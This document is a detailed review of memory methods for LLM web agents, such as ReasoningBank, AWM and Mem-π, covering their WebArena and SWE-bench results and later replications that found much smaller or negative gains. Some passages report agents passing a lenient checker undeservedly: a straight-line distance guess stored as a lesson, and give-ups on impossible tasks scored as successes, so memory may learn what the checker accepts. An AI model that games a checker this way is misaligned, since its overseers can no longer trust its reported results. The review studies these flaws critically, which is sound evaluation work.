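On WorkArena, hints raised the success rate from 42.0% to 50.3%. On both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared their method with four other memory methods. Two of these retrieve a single JEF-Hinter hint, one by matching words and the other, Mem0, with added rules for managing the store. Memory-R1 and MemRL use reinforcement learning to improve how an agent manages or chooses stored records. The best of the four, MemRL, reached 34.0% on WebArena. Wang and colleagues didn't test against ReasoningBank or AWM.

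The model declined to give a hint on 34% of WebArena tasks, including about 71% of those the agent nearly always solved alone but only about 13% of the hardest. In one published case, a shopper wanted the best storage option for 40 game cards. The nearest stored hint would have misled the agent by narrowing the search to one type of product, and the model gave no hint. In another case, the stored hint said to read the first two rows of a table, but the new request asked for the top three. The trained model changed the number to three, whereas retrieval would have returned the hint unchanged.

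The gain might be smaller in other tests. Much of it comes from the admin panel, where the agent without memory completed only 14.6% of tasks, leaving more room for hints to help. The same model without memory completed 35.9% of admin tasks in Hajimiri and colleagues' tests, which used all 182 tasks and a different setup. WebArena also contains groups of nearly identical tasks, so many of the 165 test tasks probably closely resembled tasks in the training set.

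Mem-π also takes the most computation to set up of the three designs. The second stage ran for 200 training steps with eight tasks each, or about 6,400 attempts by the agent, on eight high-end GPUs. Training requires a reliable record of whether each attempt actually succeeded, which the benchmark's checker supplied here. In use, Mem-π adds little computation, with an average of 138 tokens of hint in the agent's prompt and a call to the small model.

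Once training ends, the hint model stops learning, so it doesn't improve over a stream of tasks the way ReasoningBank is meant to. It also has no readable list of lessons, so a person can't trace a wrong hint to the attempt behind it or delete it. Wang and colleagues list traceable hints as future work.

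## How much did memory raise success and cut browsing steps in the first tests?

ReasoningBank tailors its advice to each task less than query-conditioned reuse, AdaMEM or Mem-π do. Ouyang and colleagues tested this simpler design on the 684 WebArena tasks that remain when the map tasks are excluded. They used three backbone models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and allowed up to 30 steps per attempt.

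The first tests compared an agent without memory with agents that used ReasoningBank, the rebuilt Synapse or the rebuilt AWM. These three memory methods differ only in what they extract from past attempts.

| Memory | Flash: success | Flash: steps | Pro: success | Pro: steps | Claude: success | Claude: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 9.7 | 46.7% | 8.8 | 41.7% | 8.0 |
| Synapse | 42.1% | 9.2 | 47.7% | 8.5 | 42.6% | 7.9 |
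| AWM | 44.1% | 9.0 | 47.6% | 8.7 | 40.8% | 8.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 8.3 | 53.9% | 7.4 | 46.3% | 7.3 |

With every model, the agent with ReasoningBank completed the most tasks and took the fewest steps. Compared with the agent without memory, its success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Flash, 7.2 with Pro and 4.6 with Claude, and it took 14%, 16% and 9% fewer steps, respectively.

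Whole trajectories added only 0.9 to 1.6 points. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for this. It tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a memory that was filled in advance and then frozen. On web tasks, distilled workflows or strategies can beat showing the agent the most similar past trajectories, but on tasks that involve calling software tools, several distilling methods did worse than showing those trajectories.

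Workflows raised the success rate by 3.6 points with Flash but lowered it by 0.9 with Claude, where they also added almost a step per task. In earlier tests of Agent Skill Induction, Wang and colleagues found that AWM raised a Claude agent's success rate from 32.7% to 36.3% but also lengthened its attempts from 5.6 steps to 5.9. Neither group explains the extra steps.

### How many tasks the gains amount to

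This table converts the percentages for each site back into whole tasks and shows how many more the agent completed with ReasoningBank than without memory.

| Site | Tasks | Flash | Pro | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | +20 | +12 | +12 |
| Shop admin panel | 182 | +12 | +10 | +7 |
| GitLab | 180 | +12 | +17 | +8 |
| Forum | 106 | +12 | +9 | +4 |
| Several sites at once | 29 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
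| Total | 684 | +57 | +50 | +32 |

Every entry is positive, which is better evidence than any single entry. Ouyang and colleagues report one figure per test and don't say how much it would vary between runs. Hajimiri and colleagues repeated their tests three times per site. The standard deviation of ReasoningBank's success rate was between 0.9 and 1.9 points with Gemini 3 Flash and between 1.8 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. Given that variation, an overall gain of 7 or 8 points that appears on every site is unlikely to be luck, but the gap of a point or two between Synapse and AWM could easily be luck.

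However, the results from the three models aren't fully independent. Ye and colleagues point out that earlier web experiments with these methods typically used one predetermined task order. If that order happens to favor memory, it will do so for all three models.

Ouyang and colleagues also highlight the multi-site tasks as a test of whether lessons carry over between websites, and report a "notable gain" of 4.6 points over the strongest baseline, averaged over the three models. But there are only 29 of these tasks, so Flash's rise from 10.3% to 13.8% means it completed four tasks instead of three. Across all three models, the agent with ReasoningBank succeeded in nine of 87 attempts and the agents with Synapse or no memory in five each, a difference too small to settle whether the lessons transfer.

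A step count means little without a success rate. On the same 29 tasks, AWM's agent with Flash took the fewest steps of the four, 7.7 on average, but completed only one task.

### Where the steps went

Failed attempts are usually longer than successful ones, because a lost agent keeps searching. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which compared several web agents, found that three of them took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-up windows. An agent that succeeds more often will therefore take fewer steps on average, even if its successful attempts are no shorter.

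To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues separated successful attempts from failed ones on four sites. They don't name the model, but the numbers fit the results for Flash. The percentages below come from their step counts.

| Site | Successful: no memory | Successful: ReasoningBank | Cut | Failed: no memory | Failed: ReasoningBank | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31% | 8.7 | 7.3 | 16% |
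| Shop admin panel | 8.4 | 7.0 | 17% | 10.4 | 9.5 | 9% |
| GitLab | 8.6 | 7.6 | 12% | 15.7 | 15.5 | 1% |
| Forum | 6.1 | 5.0 | 18% | 7.6 | 6.8 | 11% |

The cuts are larger for successful attempts than for failed ones on all four sites. This is encouraging, because an agent that saved steps by giving up early would mostly shorten its failed attempts.

Ouyang and colleagues report the largest cut in steps, on the shopping site, as 26.9%, but a drop from 6.8 steps to 4.7 is 31%. A drop of 2.1 steps would be 26.9% of 7.8 steps, so either the percentage or the table probably contains a typo.

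GitLab is the site where the change in success rate matters most for the overall average, which fell from 13.3 steps to 12.3. Suppose that memory had raised the success rate from 33.9% to 40.6% but left the length of both kinds of attempt alone. The average would then have been

0.406 × 8.6 + 0.594 × 15.7 ≈ 12.8

so about half of the saving on GitLab comes simply from having fewer long failures. On the other three sites, the same calculation accounts for only 10% to 15% of the saving.

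Comparing successful attempts is also flawed because the two agents succeeded on different sets of tasks. On the shop, the agent without memory completed 73 tasks and the agent with memory completed 93. If the 20 extra tasks were short, the average number of steps per successful attempt would fall even if no task took fewer steps than before.

Extra short tasks can't fully explain the lower average. The 73 successes without memory took about 496 steps in total, and the 93 with memory took about 437. Adding tasks can't reduce a total, so either some tasks got shorter or the agent with memory failed some long tasks that the other agent completed. The total also fell on the admin panel, from about 680 steps to 651, and very slightly on the forum. On GitLab it rose by about 30 steps for 12 more successes. Extra tasks of two or three steps each could explain that, but few GitLab tasks are so short.

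Some tasks would probably move between the two sets anyway, because success varies from run to run. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran a Gemini 3 Flash agent without memory three times on the shop, it completed 54% of tasks at least once but only 42% all three times.

The cleanest comparison would cover only the tasks that both agents completed. ReasoningBank stores every trajectory, so the data for its half of this comparison should exist, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report it. *An Illusion of Progress?* uses a partial remedy. For each task i that an agent completes, it divides the agent's steps Sᵢ by a reference length Ŝᵢ for that task, and averages the ratios:

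E = (1 / number of successes) × Σ Sᵢ / Ŝᵢ

A lower value means a more efficient agent. An extra success on a three-step task no longer lowers the score just because the task is short, and a long task no longer counts as an inefficient attempt. The agents still succeed on different sets of tasks.

The most striking saving in the paper was on a men's shoes purchase, which took 29 steps without memory and 10 with it. The average saving was only 0.7 to 1.4 steps per task. The agent without memory finished the purchase one step short of the 30-step limit. Under a 20-step limit it would have failed, while the agent with memory would still have succeeded. The step limit therefore partly determines how much of memory's benefit appears as saved steps and how much as completed tasks.

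### Steps saved and tokens spent

An attempt with fewer steps doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens, because the agent with memory reads extra text at every step and calls the model twice more after the attempt. Ouyang and colleagues report the average number of tokens per task for each part of the work. The last column divides each total by the success rate with Flash, the model whose gain they report alongside these token counts.

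| Memory | Browsing | Judging | Writing lessons | Total | Change | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,847 | 0 | 0 | 50,847 | | 126,000 |
| Synapse | 55,921 | 2,594 | 0 | 58,515 | +15.1% | 139,000 |
| AWM | 53,820 | 2,479 | 3,074 | 59,373 | +16.8% | 135,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 49,306 | 2,186 | 1,562 | 53,055 | +4.3% | 109,000 |

ReasoningBank's shorter attempts saved about 1,500 tokens per task, but judging and writing used about 3,700, for a net increase of 2,200 tokens, or 4.3%. Because the agent also completed more tasks, it used about 13% fewer tokens per completed task than it did without memory. With either of the other two memories, it used more tokens per completed task than without memory.

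With memory, the browsing itself used only 3% fewer tokens, although it took 14% fewer steps. If these token counts cover the same tasks as the step averages, each step used about 5,200 tokens without memory and 5,900 with it. The increase probably comes from the memory items in the prompt and the agent's discussion of them, which the model also rereads later.

Token use may differ in other implementations. In Hajimiri and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, judging and writing took 21% to 31% of ReasoningBank's tokens, depending on the site, compared with 7% in the first tests. Their agent with ReasoningBank used about 14% more tokens in total than a plain agent with the same 10-step limit.

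### Recorded pages: Mind2Web

Mind2Web tasks have a fixed number of steps, so memory can only improve the agent's choices at each step. Ouyang and colleagues tested the two Gemini models on all three test sets.

| Test set | Model | Steps right: no memory | Steps right: ReasoningBank | Whole tasks: no memory | Whole tasks: ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task (252) | Flash | 40.3% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
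| Cross-task (252) | Pro | 44.4% | 45.6% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Cross-website (177) | Flash | 31.7% | 33.9% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Cross-website (177) | Pro | 34.8% | 36.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Cross-domain (912) | Flash | 31.9% | 36.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Cross-domain (912) | Pro | 35.0% | 38.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Whole-task success rates stay between 1% and about 5% because a single wrong step fails the task. The gains in whole-task success amount to about four tasks on the cross-task set with Flash and about one on the cross-website set. The single-step scores are more informative because there are thousands of steps, and they rose by 1.2 to 4.7 points. Synapse never added a full point. AWM got fewer steps right than the agent without memory on the cross-domain set, with both models.

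Ouyang and colleagues conclude that ReasoningBank helps most on the cross-domain set, where an agent has to generalise furthest. Their results support this for Pro, but with Flash the gains on the cross-task and cross-domain sets are almost the same. "Cross-domain" here means that the tasks come from different domains than Mind2Web's training tasks. If the bank started out empty, as in the WebArena runs, the agent learned from the 912 test tasks themselves, many of which concern similar subjects. The set is also by far the longest stream, which gives the bank the most time to grow. Either the similar subjects or the longer stream could produce a gain without any transfer between domains.

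### Software bugs and a smaller model

ReasoningBank also helped outside the browser. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from software projects, which an agent solves by editing the code until the project's tests pass. Flash solved 38.8% of them with ReasoningBank, up from 34.2% without memory, a gain of 23 problems, and took 27.5 steps instead of 30.3. Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%, and its steps fell from 21.1 to 19.8. Synapse raised Flash's success rate by 1.2 points and lowered Pro's by 0.6. Ouyang and colleagues left out AWM because the agent can type any command, which makes it hard to extract common routines.

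They also tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model with public weights, on the shop tasks. It completed 17.1% of them without memory, 16.0% with Synapse, 21.4% with AWM and 24.1% with ReasoningBank, five more tasks than with AWM. ReasoningBank also cut the model's average steps from 13.7 to 11.8.

### Why the gain circulates as 8%, 20% and 34%

In an April 2026 account of the method, Jun Yan and Chen-Yu Lee, two of the paper's authors, write that ReasoningBank outperformed agents without memory "by 8.3% on WebArena and 4.6% on SWE-Bench-Verified". These are percentage-point gains, from 40.5% to 48.8% and from 34.2% to 38.8%. The relative gains are 20.5% and 13.5%.

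An earlier version of the paper claimed a relative improvement of up to 34.2%, citing a chart of memory-aware test-time scaling, in which the agent uses extra computation on each task and learns from the additional attempts or checks. The chart covers only the shop tasks with Flash. The agent completed 54.5% of them with memory and repeated rounds of checking, which is 34.2% more than the 40.6% it completed at most with repeated checking but no memory.

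The later version of the paper gives "up to 20%" instead, which matches the result for Flash on all 684 tasks. The old figure is still in circulation, and an online summary of the conference paper by Ouyang and colleagues repeats it next to the 16% cut in steps, as if both described the same experiment. (By coincidence, 34.2% is also the score of the agent without memory on SWE-bench Verified.)

Some relative gains in the paper are larger than 20%. Memory raised Gemma's low starting score on the shop tasks by 41% in relative terms, and it doubled the number of multi-site tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from two to four.

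## Do the gains hold against stronger agents, equal budgets and shuffled tasks?

The gains in the first tests came from one run per setting, with agents that completed fewer than half of the tasks without memory. In 2026, three other teams tested ReasoningBank and AWM under harder conditions. On WebArena as a whole, none measured a gain of more than about two points from ReasoningBank, and some of their tests showed a loss. Ye and colleagues, at Salesforce, started from a better agent, repeated every run and shuffled the tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues, mostly at ServiceNow, compared the methods with an agent that had no memory but could take more steps. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, compared both methods with their own memory method on four newer models.

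### A better agent and repeated runs

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini both to drive the agent and to write the lessons. They tested the agent on all 812 WebArena tasks, including the map tasks, as well as VisualWebArena's 910 tasks, which require the agent to interpret images, and SCUBA's 267 tasks in customer-management software. They ran each setting three times. They gave the lesson writer the benchmark's true verdict on each attempt because they had found LLM judges too noisy. This should favour the memory methods compared with Ouyang and colleagues' setup, where the agent had to judge its own attempts.

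Without memory, the agent completed 54.8% of the WebArena tasks. On the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, it completed 55.3%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ReasoningBank (53.9%).

| Benchmark | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena and AWM lost 0.7. Ye and colleagues used Welch's t-test to check whether the 1.5-point gain could be luck. The test compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs behind them. It gave p = 0.23, so a gap at least this large would turn up in about 23% of such comparisons if memory made no difference.

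That doesn't show memory has no effect, because three runs are too few to detect a small one. With three more runs of each agent, the scores were 54.2% without memory and 55.6% with ReasoningBank, and p fell to 0.07. These numbers could reasonably reflect a real gain of about one point, but not a gain of eight.

The effect also varied between sites. Over six runs, ReasoningBank raised success on the shop from 45.8% to 51.1% and on GitLab from 53.7% to 58.3%, but lowered it on the multi-site tasks from 34.0% to 28.1%. Part of the shortfall comes from the map, which Ouyang and colleagues had left out of their tests and where the method lowered success by 4.6 points over the first three runs.

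### How much the score changes from run to run

An agent's score varies between runs even without memory. On GitLab, the best of Ye and colleagues' three no-memory runs beat the worst by 4.4 points, although only the model's random choices and the site's behaviour had changed. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points.

Memory can add to the variation between runs because each run builds its own bank. If the agent happens to solve an early task in one run and fail it in another, it stores different lessons, uses them in later attempts, and draws further lessons from those attempts. Without memory, an early failure affects only its own task.

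Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation with and without memory in 24 cases (two memory methods on 12 sites or task groups). It was higher with memory in 17 cases, and by more than half in 11 of those. The evidence is weaker for other models. On WebArena alone, across six task groups in two task orders, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in eight of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, seven with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and five with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

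Three runs may not show the full range of results. On the shopping site, the gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst runs was 3.2 points after three runs and 8.0 after six. A researcher who ran the experiment once could have reported a large gain on that site or almost none. Cost isn't a strong reason to stop at one run, at least with a small model, since Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a full pass through WebArena without memory.

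### Shuffled tasks

Researchers usually run WebArena tasks in order of ID number. Ye and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate over a moving window of 30 tasks. In two of the three sequences, the rate started at around 75% and dropped below 40% after about task 150. The benchmark's makers may have written the simple tasks first.

This order hardly matters for an agent without memory, but an agent with memory gets an easy-to-hard curriculum, storing lessons from tasks it can do before it reaches the ones it can't. Real users don't sort their requests this way, so Ye and colleagues also ran the tasks in two random orders, three times each.

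| Task order | WebArena: AWM | WebArena: ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena: AWM | VisualWebArena: ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

On WebArena, both methods scored below the agent without memory, ReasoningBank by an average of about 4.5 points, or roughly 37 tasks. The largest losses were on GitLab, where ReasoningBank completed about 46% of tasks in the shuffled orders, compared with 53.9% without memory. Other models also did worse with memory. In the first shuffled order, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 40.6% to 37.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49.0% to 48.0%.

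On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one, and it beat the no-memory agent in all three orders. So the 4.5-point loss from shuffling on WebArena doesn't hold on every benchmark.

Shuffling doesn't reduce the chances to reuse a lesson, so reuse can't explain that loss. If a template has k variations, the second one in the stream can draw on one earlier variation, the third on two, and so on, which gives k(k − 1)/2 chances in any order. ReasoningBank searches the whole bank, so it can find a near-repeat from long ago as easily as a recent one. Shuffling does change the quality of the early lessons, because an agent that starts with hard tasks writes its first lessons from failures it may not understand.

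Another possible cause, unrelated to lessons, is that some tasks change the site. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, warns that changes left by one task can affect the outcome of another. If such changes persisted in these runs, shuffling would also alter which tasks they disrupted. Ye and colleagues report one no-memory score for all three orders. Running the no-memory agent in each shuffled order as well would separate this effect from that of the lessons.

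### Plausible lessons that don't work

Ye and colleagues read a sample of the lessons in ReasoningBank's memory to find out what was going wrong. They blame much of the trouble on underspecification, meaning that neither the task nor the instructions for writing lessons make clear enough what is allowed and what counts as success.

One recurring lesson was to use a site's API, the interface programs use to exchange data with the site directly. This is often good advice for a programmer, but the agent could only operate a browser. The model that wrote the lessons didn't have this information, so it kept recommending APIs, and the agent kept retrieving the advice. Another lesson was to ask the user for confirmation. Nobody answers during a benchmark, so some agents issued "wait" actions until they ran out of time.

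Vague requests did similar damage. Task 118 reads "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." (Bruxism is teeth grinding.) The checker expects a shop page with a mouth guard on it. The agent gave general health information, suggested seeing a dentist, and ended the task after one step without looking at the shop. After being told that it had failed, the model wrote a lesson about gathering details on a patient's symptoms before giving medical guidance, which is useless for finding products.

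The clearest case of a bad lesson spreading comes from the map. The site's route finder sometimes failed to load, and the agent then fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, differences Δφ and Δλ in latitude and longitude, and the Earth's radius R, it is

d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

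In Task 38, the agent had to determine whether someone can drive from Pittsburgh Airport to Duquesne University within an hour. It took the coordinates from the page's URL and calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, assumed various driving speeds, and estimated that the trip takes 20 to 40 minutes. The checker only tests for the word "yes", so the attempt passed. The model then stored an item titled "Use URL or page coordinates as a robust routing fallback".

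The estimate was good enough here because the true answer is nowhere near an hour, but it would be a poor way to find the exact distance or the fastest route. The item came from a real success, though, and it doesn't record how lucky the agent had been. Ye and colleagues found that the earlier this trick entered the memory, the more often the agent later retrieved and used it. Whether and when it entered depended on chance, which may help explain why ReasoningBank's results on the map tasks varied so much between runs. Their standard deviation was 3.9 points, three times that of the no-memory agent.

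All of this happened even though the verdicts were correct. A perfect judge would also have labelled the Pittsburgh attempt a success, so better judging alone can't keep lessons like this out of the bank.

Ye and colleagues tried three remedies, all applied when the model writes lessons:

- **Rubrics.** The writer sees what the checker looked for and which parts passed.
- **Feedback from the browser.** The writer sees which actions failed, such as typing into a box that had disappeared after the previous click.
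- **A clearer prompt.** It asks for procedures and facts about how a site is laid out, and rules out APIs, outside websites and requests for human confirmation.

Each remedy gave a modest improvement in the first shuffled order. Together they raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7%, and in the second shuffled order they added 1.1 points. Both scores are below the 54.8% of the agent without memory. Ye and colleagues say the remedies closed 31% of the degradation. They seem to measure the degradation from ReasoningBank's score in the default order, because the same changes close about 44% of the gap to the no-memory agent.

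The rubrics would be hard to reproduce outside a benchmark, since a person asking for a mouth guard doesn't supply a list of required phrases. The other two remedies need only information the agent's developer already has.

The researchers also tried a more flexible memory, in which a model reads each finished attempt and edits a set of files. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office software tasks, this lowered the success rate from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. The problem therefore extends beyond browser tasks and the two older methods.

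### The same tokens spent on extra steps

Hajimiri and colleagues object that judging attempts, writing lessons and rereading them all use tokens that an agent without memory could use to keep working. Their budget-matched baseline therefore has no memory but may take 15 steps, compared with 10 for the agents with memory. The baseline also reads slightly shorter pages, because a simple rule deletes text that an element repeats from the element containing it.

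They tested AWM, Agent Skill Induction and ReasoningBank on 655 tasks across the shop, the forum, the admin panel and GitLab, and ran everything three times. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash. The three rows for no-memory agents other than the budget-matched one are averages calculated from the results for each site.

| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
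| No memory | 10 | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| No memory, shorter pages | 10 | 42.6% | 63,900 |
| No memory | 15 | 45.4% | 82,700 |
| No memory, shorter pages (budget-matched baseline) | 15 | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| ReasoningBank | 10 | 39.3% | 82,600 |
| AWM | 10 | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 10 | 41.0% | 107,300 |

ReasoningBank is closest in token use to the 15-step agent that reads full pages and has no memory. Both used about 82,600 tokens per task, but the agent without memory had a success rate six percentage points higher. Shortening the pages had little effect on success, so most of that advantage came from the five extra steps.

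The other two models gave similar results. With GPT-5.4-mini, the budget-matched baseline completed 32.7% of tasks, Agent Skill Induction 29.0%, AWM 27.0% and ReasoningBank 24.6%. Token use was less closely matched here, with the baseline using 90,200 tokens per task and ReasoningBank 81,000. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the baseline completed 42.1% of tasks and used the fewest tokens, while the three methods completed between 37.0% and 40.2%.

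Memory uses tokens both when workflows are written and when the agent reads them. AWM's calls to write workflows used about 6,000 tokens per task on the shop. Its agent, which puts stored workflows in the prompt at every step, read 64,000 tokens in at most 10 steps, while the baseline read 45,000 in at most 15.

Hajimiri and colleagues also tested Qwen on the office tasks of WorkArena-L1, where memory had its best result in their study. ReasoningBank and the baseline both completed 55.6% of the tasks, but ReasoningBank used about 10% more tokens.

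### How fair is the comparison?

Ouyang and colleagues allowed ReasoningBank 30 steps per attempt. The default limit for AWM and Agent Skill Induction is 10, which cuts off many attempts that could have continued under the 30-step limit. In the first tests, for example, failed attempts on GitLab averaged more than 15 steps. Unfinished attempts are also poor material for lessons.

With Gemini 3 Flash, ReasoningBank did worse than the plain agent when both had 10 steps. A tight limit should help memory in one way, because lessons that shorten the route to an answer should let an agent finish more tasks before it runs out of steps.

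A tight step limit also makes extra steps unusually valuable to the baseline. Hajimiri and colleagues varied the limit on the forum and found that the no-memory agent improved until about 25 steps and then levelled off. Spending more tokens on steps therefore helps less at a limit of 30, and the budget-matched baseline's advantage could be smaller in Ouyang and colleagues' original setting.

The study's one check with higher step limits used Qwen on three of the sites, with 15 steps for the memory methods and 20 for the baseline. The baseline completed 48.6% of tasks and ReasoningBank about 45.2%, a gap of 3.4 points, down from 4.3 at the lower limits. Agent Skill Induction came closer, at 47.4%, but used 37% more tokens than the baseline. The study included no runs of the methods at 30 steps.

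The comparison with ReasoningBank has another weakness. The baseline, AWM and Agent Skill Induction ran on the same code with the same prompts at a temperature of 0, while ReasoningBank ran on its own released code with different prompts and a temperature of 0.7. Even with memory items in its prompt, ReasoningBank's agent read fewer tokens on the shop than the plain 10-step agent, so the two agents must have received different input. Hajimiri and colleagues don't report a run of ReasoningBank's code with the memory switched off, so it isn't clear how much of the two-point deficit to the plain agent comes from the memory and how much from the rest of the agent. This problem doesn't affect the AWM results.

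They used the standard checker for every method instead of the one in ReasoningBank's code, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with the original ones.

Hajimiri and colleagues also note that WebArena requires little long-term memory because its tasks are mostly self-contained. Their result might not hold where later tasks depend on facts from earlier ones, or where an agent does similar work every day.

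### Four more models at thirty steps

Song and colleagues limited the memory methods and the plain agent to 30 steps, and the budget-matched baseline to 50. Their setup favored the existing methods. AWM and ReasoningBank received the official verdicts and reference answers when writing lessons, the tasks came in ID order, and ReasoningBank ran in its more compute-intensive form, which compares several attempts at each task. Each score averages eight attempts per task over three complete runs on the 764 single-site tasks.

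| Model | No memory | Budget-matched | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 65.1% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 41.9% | 37.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 37.3% |

With all four models, ReasoningBank beat the plain agent by 0.2 to 1.5 points but lost to the agent with extra steps. AWM was slightly worse than no memory every time. The extra steps helped the weaker models by two or three points and GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.9, which fits the idea that a 30-step limit rarely stops a strong agent.

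On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, ReasoningBank gained 0.2 to 1.3 points over no memory, compared with 4.6 and 3.4 points in the first tests.

These rows also mostly support Ye and colleagues on variance. Across the five sites and four models, ReasoningBank's standard deviation was higher than the plain agent's in 13 of 20 cases, including all ten with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was lower on every site with Gemini.

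Song and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had no incentive to tune the older ones. With Gemini, their plain agent scored within a point of Hajimiri and colleagues' plain agent on the four sites that both studies used, although one could take 30 steps and the other only 10. Yet Hajimiri and colleagues had gained more than eight points on the admin panel by raising the limit from 10 steps to 15. Differences between the two agents could have cancelled out the effect of the longer limit, so we can't equate a step limit in one study with the same limit in another.

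### Why the first tests found more

The usual explanation for the conflicting results is that models have improved. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that modern models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that earlier memories supplied, and Ye and colleagues found that memory added little to an agent that already scored above 50% without it. On this view, both sets of results are correct, and lessons helped the agents that lacked these skills.

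That can't be the full explanation. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 33.8% of the tasks without memory, fewer than any model in the first tests, and ReasoningBank added only 0.8 points. Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they re-tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Ouyang and colleagues had used, and ran the tasks in the default order. The table compares the two studies on the four single-site groups they share, using averages calculated from the results for each site.

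| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 655 tasks | No memory | ReasoningBank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, one run | 48.4% | 55.7% | 7.3 points |
| Ye and colleagues, three runs | 52.7% | 54.9% | 2.2 points |

The two studies report nearly the same results for agents with memory and differ mainly in their results for agents without it. Ye and colleagues' agent without memory scored about four points higher with the same model, presumably because of its harness, the program that shows the model each page and carries out its actions. The lessons in the first tests may have partly made up for weaknesses in the harness, such as trouble with filters or long lists, in which case they would help less with a better harness. The two studies also used different checkers and labelled attempts differently, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

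Chance variation in a single run could explain some of the remaining difference. Judging by the spread between Ye and colleagues' runs, a gain measured from one run of each agent would typically be off by about two points. A five-point difference between the studies is large for that kind of error, though not impossible, and the original gains appeared on every site.

Task order explains the least of the difference in gains. Song and colleagues used the default order throughout, and Ye and colleagues found the smaller gain in that same order, before shuffling the tasks. The shuffled runs show that even the small gain may depend on a favorable task order.

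### What WebArena can still measure

Small gains are harder to interpret because WebArena mis-scores a fair number of attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 23 WebArena attempts that the checker had marked as failures and found that five had succeeded. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review attempts at all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It builds on *AgentRewardBench*, an earlier study that also found that rule-based checkers can undercount successes.

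Many grading errors come from matching text too strictly. Task 329 asks how much a customer spent in the shop on a certain date. The customer spent nothing, and Ye and colleagues' agent correctly replied "$0.00" after checking all 37 orders. The expected answer was "0", so the checker treated "0.00" as a different word and failed the attempt. The model then had to explain a failure that hadn't happened, and it wrote a lesson about looking for purchases made under other accounts.

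The checker also passes attempts that it shouldn't. For impossible tasks, the reference answer is "N/A", and the checker often accepts a missing answer. Song and colleagues had an LLM judge look for lucky passes among 7,937 accepted attempts. It flagged 412, of which 345 had no final answer. Human reviewers checked 94 of the flagged attempts and agreed with the judge on 86. An agent that gives up or crashes on an impossible task can therefore pass, and a memory that relies on the checker's verdict records giving up as a success.

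If both agents face the same faulty checker, the comparison is still fair, but the errors shrink the gain that memory could show, because no lesson can help on a task that the checker will fail whatever the agent does. When researchers give the lesson writer the official verdicts, the errors also reach the memory, which may then teach the agent what the checker accepts. An LLM judge avoids that problem but makes its own mistakes.

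Several teams have repaired parts of the benchmark. *Surfer 2* corrected the labels of 71 tasks. WebArena-Verified uses audited tasks and reference answers, and its checkers always give the same verdict on the same attempt, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). *Web$hell* (2026) adds that the checker examines the agent's recorded interactions as well as its final answer. However, 23 of the 812 tasks rely on a copy of Wikipedia that the *Web$hell* team couldn't download. All three re-tests of memory used the original tasks and some form of the original checker.

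Current scores need the same care, because teams mark them differently.

| System | Version of WebArena | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act | Original, every verdict checked by hand | 75.7% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | Original, some answers and checkers corrected | 73.6% |
| NorthCUA Pro | Verified | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Verified | 67.3% |

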